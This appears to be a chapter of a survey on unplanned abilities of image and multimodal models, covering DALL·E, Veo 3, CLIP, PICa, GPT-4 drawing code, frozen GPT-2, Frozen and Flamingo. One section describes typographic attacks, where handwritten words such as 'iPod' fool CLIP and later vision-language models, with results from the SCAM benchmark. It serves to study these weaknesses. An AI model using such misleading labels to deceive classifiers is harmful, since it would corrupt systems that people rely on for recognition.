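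OpenAI followed up the discovery by testing DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual intelligence test widely used in the twentieth century. Each problem is a pattern of figures with the last one missing, and the person taking the test has to work out the rule. The missing figure is at the bottom right, the corner that DALL·E can fill in. DALL·E often solved problems that continue a simple pattern or need basic geometry, as in sets B and C. It sometimes solved problems in set D, which involve reordering figures or combining them by logical rules, and it got almost none right in set E, the hardest.

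OpenAI then inverted the colours of the problems. The rules stayed the same, so a person should do just as well, but DALL·E generally did worse. It may have seen some of the original problems on the web, where inverted copies would be rare, or it may have seen many more dark drawings on light backgrounds than the reverse. Either way, it had not learned to apply the rules regardless of colour, and OpenAI concluded that the model's abilities might be brittle in unexpected ways.

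### Could the web have supplied the examples?

Many pictures on the web show one thing in two versions. Drawing tutorials put a photograph beside a sketch, restorers publish before-and-after pictures, and shops show a design next to the phone case it is printed on. The captions often explain how the two versions are related. Nobody has published a count of such pictures in DALL·E's training data, but if, for example, they made up one in 10,000, it would have trained on 25,000 of them.

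Many such two-panel pictures would have remained in the data after OpenAI prepared it. OpenAI discarded pictures whose longer side was more than twice the shorter and cropped the rest to squares. A long strip with two square panels would have lost much of each, but two panels that together formed a nearly square picture would have stayed almost whole. Photographs of lakes even provide a natural example of turning a picture upside down, since the lower half mirrors the upper.

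DALL·E could also have learned the parts of the skill from single pictures. It could learn what a sketch looks like from captioned sketches, and how to make one part of a picture resemble another from a photograph of two similar puppies. Redrawing a cat would then require combining these separately learned skills. That would be more impressive generalisation than repeating a familiar layout, but the published examples can't show which happened.

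Retraining the model without the two-version pictures would show how much the ability depends on them. Gao and colleagues' comparison of web crawls came close to such a test for code, and it showed that filtering can remove much of an accidental ability. Web examples probably explain a large part of DALL·E's ability, because it would be strange for a model to follow a caption with "the exact same cat on the top" without ever having seen a picture in two panels. The ability would still be unplanned, since OpenAI did not collect those pictures to teach redrawing.

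### Veo 3, a later parallel in video

The closest later parallel to DALL·E's redrawing comes from Veo 3, a video model that Google announced in May 2025. Given a picture and an instruction, it produces an eight-second video that starts from the picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used this format to set it tasks that have little to do with making films. For example, they might supply a photograph and ask for all the outlines to turn black while everything else fades away. The last frame of a successful video is an edge map, which computer-vision researchers normally get from a specialised network.

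Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3. They first tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results by eye. The model sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve attempts, traced edges in eleven and solved a small Sudoku in eight. It succeeded only once each at colouring a black-and-white picture and popping numbered bubbles in order. The researchers take any success as a sign that the model has an ability, and a high success rate as a sign that the ability is reliable.

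They measured performance on seven more tasks with larger samples. The table shows four of these, with the best result out of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Outlining objects (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Separating 1 to 9 animals and lining them up | up to 93% | about 69% by guessing |
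| Solving mazes of 5 by 5 squares | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Allowing ten attempts raises some of these figures considerably. In the animal task, a video counts as correct if it shows the right number of animals. Guessing a number from one to nine would succeed one time in nine on a single attempt, but about 69 percent of the time, or $1-(8/9)^{10}$, at least once in ten. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing, so Veo 3's 93 percent is a real improvement but less impressive than it looks. The maze result is stronger, because a program tracked the circle through every frame and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall.

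Veo 3 improved on Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier, in December 2024. Wiedemer and colleagues call Veo 3's abilities emergent, but they compare two generations of a product and do not relate the scores to model size, so their results don't show whether the abilities are emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

Veo 3 made consistent errors on some tasks. In one test, it was shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It managed changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing, because it tended to turn or flip the object along the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered these scores further, so chance alone did not explain the errors. On simple patterns modelled on Raven's matrices, Veo 3 succeeded in 4 to 12 of 12 attempts,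 depending on the pattern, but it failed a harder visual IQ puzzle. DALL·E had shown a similar decline from easy sets to hard ones more than four years earlier.

### Whether Veo 3 had really never trained for this

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that Veo 3 was neither trained nor adapted for the tasks, because its training objective was to produce video. Of the classic image-processing tasks they tried, only removing noise resembles something such models are directly trained to do. This is a good argument about what the developers aimed at, but it doesn't show what the training videos contained. The web has plenty of videos of people solving puzzles, restoring photographs or drawing.

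One result in the study does seem to reflect the training data. When outlining objects, Veo 3 scored 0.74 when prompted for a green background and 0.66 when prompted for a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because film-makers often use green screens.

Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it. For some tasks, including the Sudoku, Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably found the solution and Veo 3 only drew it. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot-navigation task from the picture alone. For those tasks, Veo 3 seems to have helped find the solutions as well as draw them.

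The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. The researchers tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern. With random patterns, the best wording succeeded 68 percent of the time and the worst 4 percent. They conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may find better prompts. That is a fair claim about ability, but scores from carefully chosen prompts and the best of ten attempts overstate how well the model will do for a user with one prompt and one attempt.

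Critics have focused on this unreliability. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, making six videos for each prompt. The model could find a large, distinct object in a scene but missed tiny ones. It could follow a short path with few turns but almost always failed on long routes with many branches. Guo and colleagues call such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but see promise in using them alongside models built for reasoning.

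A video can also end with the right picture after impossible steps. *Beyond the Last Frame*, a December 2025 study of this problem, reports that Veo 3.1, the next version, scores 66 percent when only the final frame counts and less than 30 percent when the whole video has to be correct. The maze test by Wiedemer and colleagues avoids this weakness because it checks every step, but many of their other tests check only single frames.

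*ViGoR-Bench* (2026) uses the phrase "Illusion of Reasoning" for videos that look consistent but break the rules of the task. On this benchmark, Kling 1.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 77.0 percent for visual quality but solved 1.6 percent of the problems. Kling 1.6 dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to Veo 3 or newer models. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) treats the Veo 3 study as early evidence that a video model can solve simple tasks without training for them, but leaves open whether such models learn the structure of the world well enough to reason about space and time.

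## What CLIP was built to recognise and what else it could do

OpenAI announced CLIP alongside DALL·E in January 2021. CLIP scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, but doesn't generate either. OpenAI built it to recognise what pictures show without having to collect labelled examples for each new task. During development, a researcher noticed that CLIP was also learning to read words inside pictures. This unplanned ability was useful, but it meant that a handwritten label could fool CLIP.

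### Training on matching pairs

Most image classifiers at the time chose from a fixed list of categories, and people had to label many example pictures for each category. Labelling the 14 million pictures in ImageNet took more than 25,000 workers, according to OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*. OpenAI wanted to train CLIP instead on the many pictures on the web that already had text beside them.

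Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of pictures and text for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, taken largely from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

OpenAI first trained a model to write the caption for each picture. This is hard, because the text beside a photograph of a dog might be "Rex at the beach" or "best birthday ever". The captioning model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words but not their order. Training the simpler model to pick the right caption, instead of predicting its words, made learning another four times faster. CLIP was therefore trained to match whole captions to pictures.

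CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length, 768 numbers in the best version. CLIP scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The result, called the cosine similarity, lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the two lists are more alike.

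Suppose a training step uses three pictures, each with its own caption. The table shows invented similarity scores from partway through training. The photograph of the dog has a bicycle in the background.

| | "my dog on the beach" | "a red bicycle" | "tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the bicycle | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Photograph of the soup | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

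To turn a row into probabilities, the program multiplies each score by a number (say 10), raises *e* to the result and divides by the total for the row. For the dog photograph, the correct caption gets $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.67. The correct captions for the bicycle and soup photographs get 0.94 and 0.84. The program then does the same down each column to find the right picture for each caption, and the correct picture gets 0.84 in each case.

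The loss is the average negative logarithm of these six probabilities, about 0.19. It would be 1.10 if all nine scores were equal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the three scores for the true pairs and lower the other six, so the dog photograph's score with the bicycle caption will fall. This method is called contrastive training. For $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{a s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{a s_{ji}}}\right]$$

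Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $a$ is the multiplier, which CLIP learns along with its weights. The first fraction covers the rows of the table and the second covers the columns.

OpenAI used 32,768 image-caption pairs at a time, which gives more than a billion scores per step. With so many captions to choose from, a rough idea of the picture is rarely enough to find the right one. Several hundred might mention a dog, so it helps to recognise the breed, the beach or the name on the collar.

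### Turning category names into a classifier

To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP scores the picture against every caption and picks the category whose caption scores highest. The calculation resembles the linear probe OpenAI used on Image GPT, but CLIP's text encoder produces the weights from the category names, so nobody has to fit them to labelled pictures.

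The wording of the prompt matters, as it did for GPT-3. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the bird, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that single-word captions were rare in the training data. Putting the category name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

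With these captions, CLIP classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without having trained on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network that had trained on them. The best earlier attempt to classify ImageNet pictures without such training, from 2016, had reached 11.5 percent, though with far less data and computing power.

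OpenAI had designed CLIP to achieve its ImageNet result, which held up fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Ordinary ImageNet models do much worse on sketches or objects in odd positions, and CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75 percent. When the researchers used ImageNet's labels to fit a classifier to CLIP's image features, its ImageNet score rose to 85.4 percent, but its average on seven other image collections fell slightly. This suggests that some of what a model learns from ImageNet's labels is useful only on ImageNet.

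"Zero-shot" is a slightly generous description of these results, because the researchers repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on sets of thousands of labelled pictures while developing it. Someone with a new task wouldn't have those pictures. Copies of test pictures in the training data seem to have mattered less. The researchers checked 35 test collections for such copies and estimated that they raised the score on any one collection by at most 0.6 points.

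CLIP's accuracy varied widely from task to task. Radford and colleagues compared it on 27 datasets with classifiers they had trained on ResNet-50's features using each task's labels, and CLIP scored higher on 16. The table below shows some of its scores next to what random guessing would give. These scores come from a version with a slightly lower input resolution than the best one, so the ImageNet figure is 75.3 instead of 76.2.

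| Task | Categories | CLIP | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 10 | 99.3% | 10% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 37 | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 75.3% | 0.1% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 50.3% | 2.3% |
| Types of aircraft | 100 | 36.1% | 1% |
| Tumours in lymph-node tissue | 2 | 58.8% | 50% |
| Counting objects in a scene | 8 | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Distance to the nearest car | 4 | 23.1% | 25% |

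The pattern mostly makes sense given that people writing captions online often name a dog's breed but rarely say how far away the nearest car is. Single scores can also be erratic, as a smaller version of CLIP got 44.0 percent on the car task.

CLIP identified the pet breeds far more accurately than the five people OpenAI tested, who averaged 54 percent without examples. The people's average rose to 76 percent after they saw one picture of each breed, but CLIP had no good way to use a single example. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features needed about four labelled pictures per category to match what CLIP achieved from the category names alone.

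CLIP also has to pick one of the captions it is given, even if none is suitable. In one test, OpenAI gave it photographs of faces and a set of labels for race and gender, along with a few offensive labels such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave an offensive label to 32.3 percent of the people aged 20 or under. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, without changing the model's weights, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

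### Reading and recognising places

According to the credits in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. Radford and colleagues write that they noticed this early in the project and that the ability seemed to improve steadily throughout. They then tested it on five datasets, so the CLIP paper already covered reading.

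CLIP recognised 90 percent of words cut out of photographs but only 51 percent of house numbers from street views. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it got 88 percent right, while a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels got 92.5 percent. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures resembling MNIST's digits.

CLIP did best with printed words. The researchers turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of black text on white, then trained a classifier on the numbers CLIP produced for each picture to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier was right 80.5 percent of the time. None of the 56 other image models got above 59 percent, and guessing would give about 50. CLIP was therefore picking up some of the sentences' meaning as well as the shapes of the letters.

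CLIP's training rewards reading text in images, although OpenAI did not choose the data or the loss for that purpose. If a photograph shows a shop front and the caption names the shop, a network that can read the sign will match the two more easily. Such examples were in the data because people had put them on the web for their own reasons, as were the examples from which GPT-3 learned to program.

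The researchers also noticed during development that CLIP recognised many places. To measure this, they built a test with 100 photographs from each of 211 countries. The version in the table above named the right country 32.7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for guessing. In a second test, they matched each photograph to the most similar of a million pictures with known coordinates and used that picture's location as the answer. This put 13.9 percent of the photographs within a kilometre of the right spot and 32.9 percent within 25 kilometres, similar to several systems built for the purpose.

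Place recognition is closer to a designed ability than reading is. OpenAI's search terms included the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, many of which must have been the names of cities and landmarks. The researchers deliberately collected pictures of a very wide range of named things, though they hadn't set out to build a system that identifies where photographs were taken.

### Steering image generators

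Within weeks of the announcement, people outside OpenAI were using CLIP to make pictures. OpenAI had released a small version of CLIP but not the network that generates DALL·E's pictures. In January 2021, Ryan Murdock, a programmer and artist, published The Big Sleep, a program that combined CLIP with BigGAN, an older image generator. BigGAN turns a list of numbers into a picture and can't take captions.

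The Big Sleep starts with an arbitrary list of numbers, and BigGAN generates a picture from it. CLIP then scores how well the picture matches the user's caption. Because both networks are made of ordinary arithmetic, the program can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the score. It adjusts the numbers to raise the score, generates a new picture and repeats this hundreds of times. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Later in 2021, Katherine Crowson's combination of CLIP with a newer generator, VQGAN, became popular with digital artists.

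OpenAI had used CLIP to choose the best of DALL·E's finished pictures, but CLIP's training did not include drawing, and the CLIP paper did not test this use. Radford and colleagues did write that CLIP could lead to new applications "that are hard for us to envision today", as had happened with language models.

CLIP's matching score is an odd guide for drawing because any change that raises it counts as an improvement. Some of the pictures contained fragments of the caption's words. CLIP can read text in images, so writing "lighthouse" across a picture is one way to raise its score for a caption about a lighthouse.

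### Units that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a word

On 4 March 2021, Goh and colleagues published a study that helps explain this behaviour by examining individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. An artificial neuron computes one of the many numbers in a network's inner layers, and researchers say it "fires" when that number is high. For each neuron, Goh's team examined the pictures that made it fire most, pictures a program had generated to make it fire, and images of English words.

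Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found a neuron in CLIP that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. They compare this one with a neuron that neuroscientists reported in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. In Inception v1, an earlier image network, a neuron that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings or text.

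Other neurons respond to emotions, regions of the world, seasons or brands. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand for one neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 percent of the pictures that made it fire most strongly were related to him. It fires more weakly for people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 neurons and could interpret 76 percent of them.

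CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises and represents them by combinations of neurons. Goh and colleagues compare the neurons to topics, since each responds to many loosely related things. Some of the associations are prejudiced, such as one neuron's link between Islam and terrorism.

The CLIP paper had tested which pictures CLIP could classify but had not examined single neurons in this way. In hindsight, multimodal neurons are a plausible result of the training, because a photograph of Spider-Man, a comic about him and a page with his name on it can all have similar captions. Goh and colleagues make the same point, but they also stress that these neurons differ in kind from those researchers had found in earlier image networks.

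### Errors caused by written labels

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, the model can mistake the name for the object. When Goh and colleagues showed CLIP a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written across it eight times, it gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. It also classified a real apple with a paper "iPod" label as an iPod. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the image, and a poodle as a piggy bank when a neuron associated with money was activated.

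After the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, Radford suggested investigating the errors this could cause, and Chelsea Voss confirmed them, according to the credits in Goh and colleagues. The researchers call them typographic attacks. They need only a pen and paper, while other ways of fooling image networks usually require a computer to design a special pattern.

The five reading tests in the CLIP paper could not have revealed the problem, because they measured whether CLIP could read and contained no pictures in which the writing contradicted the object. In the training data, the two usually agree. A picture with "iPod" written on it is likely to have a caption about iPods, so treating the word as evidence helps CLIP match pictures to captions. It leads to errors when someone uses CLIP to name objects, especially if that person wants a wrong answer.

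CLIP's unplanned ability to read also made it vulnerable to misleading written labels, which don't affect an image network that can't read. A developer who doesn't know that a model can read has no reason to test it with such labels. OpenAI knew that CLIP could read and had measured how well, but it still took a separate investigation to find the weakness.

Part of the problem was the captions CLIP had to choose from. People outside OpenAI soon reported that better wording greatly reduced the errors. Neither "a photo of an apple" nor "a photo of an iPod" fully describes an apple with an "iPod" label on it, but a caption such as "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod" matches both the object and the word. This helps only if the user expects the label, so it is a weak defence against someone trying to cause an error.

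Misleading labels still caused errors in newer, large models that answer questions about pictures. Many of these models connect an image encoder from CLIP or a close relative to a language model, so they can inherit the weakness along with the ability to read. In 2025, Justus Westerhoff and colleagues tested a range of models on SCAM, their collection of 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten words. They found that models were especially vulnerable if their image encoder was easy to fool on its own. Larger language models reduced the errors, even though they also understood the text in the pictures better.

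## Text-trained models applied to images

A model trained only on text can work with images if something else converts between images and the model's inputs or outputs. From 2020 to 2022, people tried this in three ways: they gave GPT-3 written descriptions of images, had it write instructions that other software could draw, and connected image encoders to language models whose weights they left unchanged. Some of these systems' abilities came from the text training and some from the added parts. Several experiments included runs with one part missing, which helps to tell the two apart.

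### Describing the picture in words

GPT-3 can't process images, so Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) gave it sentences describing pictures and had it answer questions about the pictures, a task called visual question answering (VQA). They presented this method, named PICa, in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*.

In PICa, a captioning model writes a sentence about the picture, and a tagging service lists the things in it. The program puts this text and the question into a prompt, after up to 16 worked examples in the same layout, and GPT-3 continues the prompt with an answer. One caption described people with umbrellas standing in a car park as it snowed. When asked for the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen, GPT-3 answered "32 degrees", using the caption's mention of snow and its own knowledge of the freezing point in Fahrenheit.

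Yang and colleagues tested PICa on OK-VQA, a set of 14,055 questions that people can't answer from the picture alone. PICa scored 48.0 percent using GPT-3, which had not trained on images. The best earlier system scored 39.4 percent, although it had trained on all of OK-VQA's training questions and could look up facts in Google Images, Wikipedia and a database of common knowledge.

PICa used up to 80 examples per question to score 48.0 percent. For each question, it used CLIP to find the most similar examples in a larger pool, put them into five different prompts and kept the answer to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. With a single prompt and 16 randomly chosen examples, PICa still scored 43.3 percent, enough to beat the earlier system.

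GPT-3 could answer many of the questions without any description of the picture. When Yang and colleagues left the caption blank, the full method scored 30.1 percent. Replacing the machine's caption and tags with five human-written captions raised the score to 53.3 percent. GPT-3 could therefore have used more information than the captioning model gave it.

Relying on captions hurt performance more on VQAv2, a test with many questions about details such as colours and numbers of objects. PICa scored 56.1 percent, against 73.8 percent for Oscar, a system trained on the task. Yang and colleagues cite human scores of 57.5 percent with only a caption and 83.3 percent with the picture. GPT-3 did about as well as people given only a caption, so most of its shortfall probably comes from what the captions left out. In one example, the caption mentioned a man on a snowboard but not the colour of his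 red jacket, and GPT-3 guessed black.

In PICa, only the captioning model processed the images, a task its developers had trained it to do. GPT-3 supplied facts, such as the year the motorcycle was invented, and could pick up a question format from examples. OpenAI did not plan for GPT-3 to answer questions about photographs, but here it only had to answer a question about a short text, which is an ordinary task for a language model.

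### Drawing by writing code

GPT-3 can also produce text that other software turns into a picture. In July 2020, the designer Jordan Singer demonstrated a plug-in for Figma, a program for designing apps and websites. A user described an app in English, GPT-3 wrote a structured description of the screen, and the plug-in placed the buttons, icons and text on the canvas. When Singer asked for an app with a feed of photos and a few icons, the resulting layout looked much like Instagram's. People used GPT-3 to make web pages in a similar way that month. GPT-3's training data contained plenty of text that lists the parts of a screen in order.

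Drawing an animal requires more knowledge of shapes. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams as lines, circles and coordinates. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The researchers then removed the horn's code, altered the rest and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back, which it did. To place the horn correctly, a model has to work out from the coordinates which shape is the head.

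Bubeck and colleagues stress that their version of GPT-4 was not multimodal, so they treat the unicorn as a pure language model's drawing. They did not have full details of the training data, so it is hard to say how much similar code it contained. OpenAI designed the GPT-4 it announced in March 2023 to accept images as well as text, so the released model's drawings are weaker evidence of what a network can learn from text alone.

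GPT-4 was often better at placing objects than at drawing them. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) includes code in which GPT-4 starts a person with a red circle at the coordinates (1, 1) and a bus with another at (4, 3). The bus is unrecognisable, but it is correctly placed up and to the right of the person. The system passes such sketches to an image generator, which makes the objects recognisable. GPT-3.5, which took in only text, tended to leave out objects or draw them with too little detail. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 did better because of images in its training, because it was a stronger model in general, or both.

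GPT-4 still had trouble with simple geometry. *Beyond Words* (2023) reports that it failed when simply asked to draw a circle inside a hexagon and a square inside the circle. It did worse when the prompt listed the steps, drawing a second circle in place of the hexagon, and succeeded only when it worked through the problem in stages. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could draw figures that contain smaller versions of themselves, but that TikZ was the hardest format for it. GPT-3.5 produced a Sierpiński triangle, a famous figure of this kind, but had probably memorised it.

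By late 2026, drawing through code had become much more reliable. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures as text. In an answer he saved in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 uses a canvas 400 units wide and 300 high. It first draws the ground as a brown line from (0, 250) to (400, 250), which is near the bottom because SVG measures down from the top, and then draws the bicycle. On 17 November 2026, Willison published twelve drawings by four models at three levels of effort, and all twelve showed a recognisable pelican.

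Willison titled a post of 28 November 2026 *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*. That is one user's judgement, but code does have a practical advantage, because a user can move a wheel or change a colour by editing one line. Useful or not, the pelicans drawn by the leading models of 2026 can't show what text alone would have taught those models, because they also accept images as input. The test is also well known, and Willison has written about what would happen if AI companies trained for it, which would make drawing the pelican a designed ability.

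Willison reported in 2025 that Anthropic researchers had found an internal feature (a pattern in the numbers that a network computes) that becomes active at the eyes of a face made of typed characters. The same feature responds to eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. A model with such a feature can use what it has learned from descriptions of faces when it writes drawing code. The feature resembles CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, except that all its inputs are text.

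### GPT-2 with new ends

A caption can leave out details such as the colour of a jacket, so it would be better to give the language model the picture itself. In March 2021, *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues) tested whether the inner layers of GPT-2, trained only on text, could process other kinds of data without further training.

"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" adapted GPT-2 to classify images by freezing the layers that do nearly all of its computation and replacing its input and output layers. For CIFAR-10, a test that involves sorting small pictures into ten categories, the researchers cut each picture into 64 squares. The new input layer converted each square into a list of numbers of the length GPT-2 uses for a token, and the new output layer converted GPT-2's last list into a score for each category. They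 trained only these two layers and some small sets of weights that rescale numbers or mark positions, together 0.086 percent of the network. The new layers handled one square at a time, so any comparison between squares had to happen in layers that had learned from text.

The frozen network performed about as well as transformers with no frozen layers on seven tasks, including classifying images, recalling strings of bits, and classifying proteins. On CIFAR-10, a large frozen GPT-2 classified 72.1 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 70.3 percent for a small transformer whose layers were all trained on the pictures. Lu and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's layers might suit any kind of computation.

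"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" reports a control experiment in which a GPT-2 with random weights was frozen and the same small parts were trained around it as for the text-trained model. The random-weight model reached 61.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a text-trained GPT-2 of the same size reached 68.2 percent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the architecture and the newly trained parts, and the text training added 6.5 points.

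The comparison with full training depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and a network is more easily destabilized when all its weights are being trained than when most are frozen. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for all but one of their tasks. When they unfroze all of GPT-2 at that rate, it got only 32.9 percent on CIFAR-10.

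In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (July 2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They chose the best rate for each network using pictures set aside for this purpose. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and on a harder version in which the network receives a grey picture as 1,024 separate pixels.

| GPT-2 network | CIFAR-10 in squares | CIFAR-10 in single pixels |
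|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, starting from random weights | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, starting from text | 77.7% | 67.8% |

With a suitable learning rate, full training beat freezing on all four tasks. Rothermel and colleagues conclude that the earlier result was an artefact of the fixed rate. They also found faults in the code for one of the other tasks, which asks for the result of nested list operations. The code cut off long problems after 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, so no network could have solved those problems properly.

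Part of the original claim held up. In the frozen networks, text-trained weights beat random ones on every task. In the fully trained networks, starting from text-trained weights made no difference when images were split into squares, but added almost six points when they were split into single pixels. So GPT-2 had learned something from text that helps with long sequences in general, but it still had to learn to recognise trucks and cats from the labelled pictures. The broader idea stayed popular for years, and *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) still treats it as a common assumption that needs testing.

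### Frozen, with a picture in place of two words

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, published in June 2021, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a text-trained model to apply its knowledge of the world to images, as well as its skill with sequences. They also wanted it to learn new image tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Their system, Frozen, combines an image encoder with a language model of 7 billion parameters that had been trained only on web text.

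In Frozen's transformer, each text token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers before it reaches the first layer. These lists don't have to correspond to real words, so Frozen's encoder can turn a picture into two lists of the same length, which go before the text as if they were two extra tokens.

The researchers trained the encoder on about three million pictures with captions. For a picture $x$ with a caption of tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, training maximises

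$$\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(y_l \mid v_\phi(x),\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1}\big)$$

Here $v_\phi(x)$ stands for the two lists that the encoder makes from the picture. This is the usual next-token objective, but training adjusts only the encoder's weights, $\phi$, and leaves the language model's weights, $\theta$, unchanged. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the model gives the word "dog" a low probability. The program calculates how the two lists must change to raise that probability, then adjusts the encoder so that its lists change in that way. The encoder gradually learns to turn pictures into a form that the language model can already use.

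Frozen was trained only on image captions, but it could answer questions about images. It scored 29.5 percent on VQAv2 with no examples in the prompt and 38.2 percent with four. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a blind version, with a black rectangle in place of every picture, and it scored 26.2 and 33.3 percent. The pictures added only three to five points. The rest of the score came from the language model's predictions of likely answers and from the examples in the prompt.

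Frozen's use of facts is better evidence of what text training can supply. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, the system named the Wright brothers. It can't have learned this from the captions, because the people who prepared them had replaced names with general words such as "person". The language model supplied the inventors' names after the encoder conveyed that the image showed an aeroplane. But the researchers picked this example from several attempts, and Frozen scored only 12.6 percent on OK-VQA. With a language model of 400 million weights instead of 7 billion, the score fell to 6.6 percent.

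The researchers also gave Frozen a prompt with pictures of two kinds of object, labelled with invented names such as "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name the object in another picture. It was right up to 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With five invented names, it did no better than chance. The ability to learn a new word from the prompt carried over only weakly from text to pictures.

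When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained the language model along with the encoder, the zero-example score on VQAv2 fell from 29.5 to 24.0 percent. When they trained the whole system from random weights on the captions, it scored zero. The three million captions contain very few questions and answers, so the ability to answer questions must have come from the language model's earlier training on text.

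### Flamingo

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, April 2022) uses the same idea with a far larger language model and far more images. It started from Chinchilla, a text-only model with 70 billion weights, which stayed frozen during training. The complete system has 80 billion weights.

The image encoder learned by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP did, and the researchers then froze it too. A small network called a resampler condenses its output into 64 lists of numbers, whatever the size of the picture or the length of the video. Frozen had put the picture in front of the text, but Flamingo brings it in at many depths. Between the layers of Chinchilla, the researchers inserted new layers that let each text token draw on the picture just before it. Each new layer adds its result to the numbers that pass through the network:

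$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,g(h, v)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the previous layer's output, $v$ is the condensed picture, $g$ is the new layer's computation, and $\alpha$ is a number that training adjusts. Because $\alpha$ starts at 0 and tanh(0) is 0, the new layers have no effect at first, and the system behaves exactly like Chinchilla. If $\alpha$ grows to 0.5, the new layer's output is scaled to 46 percent. Without this gradual start, training was less stable and the results were worse.

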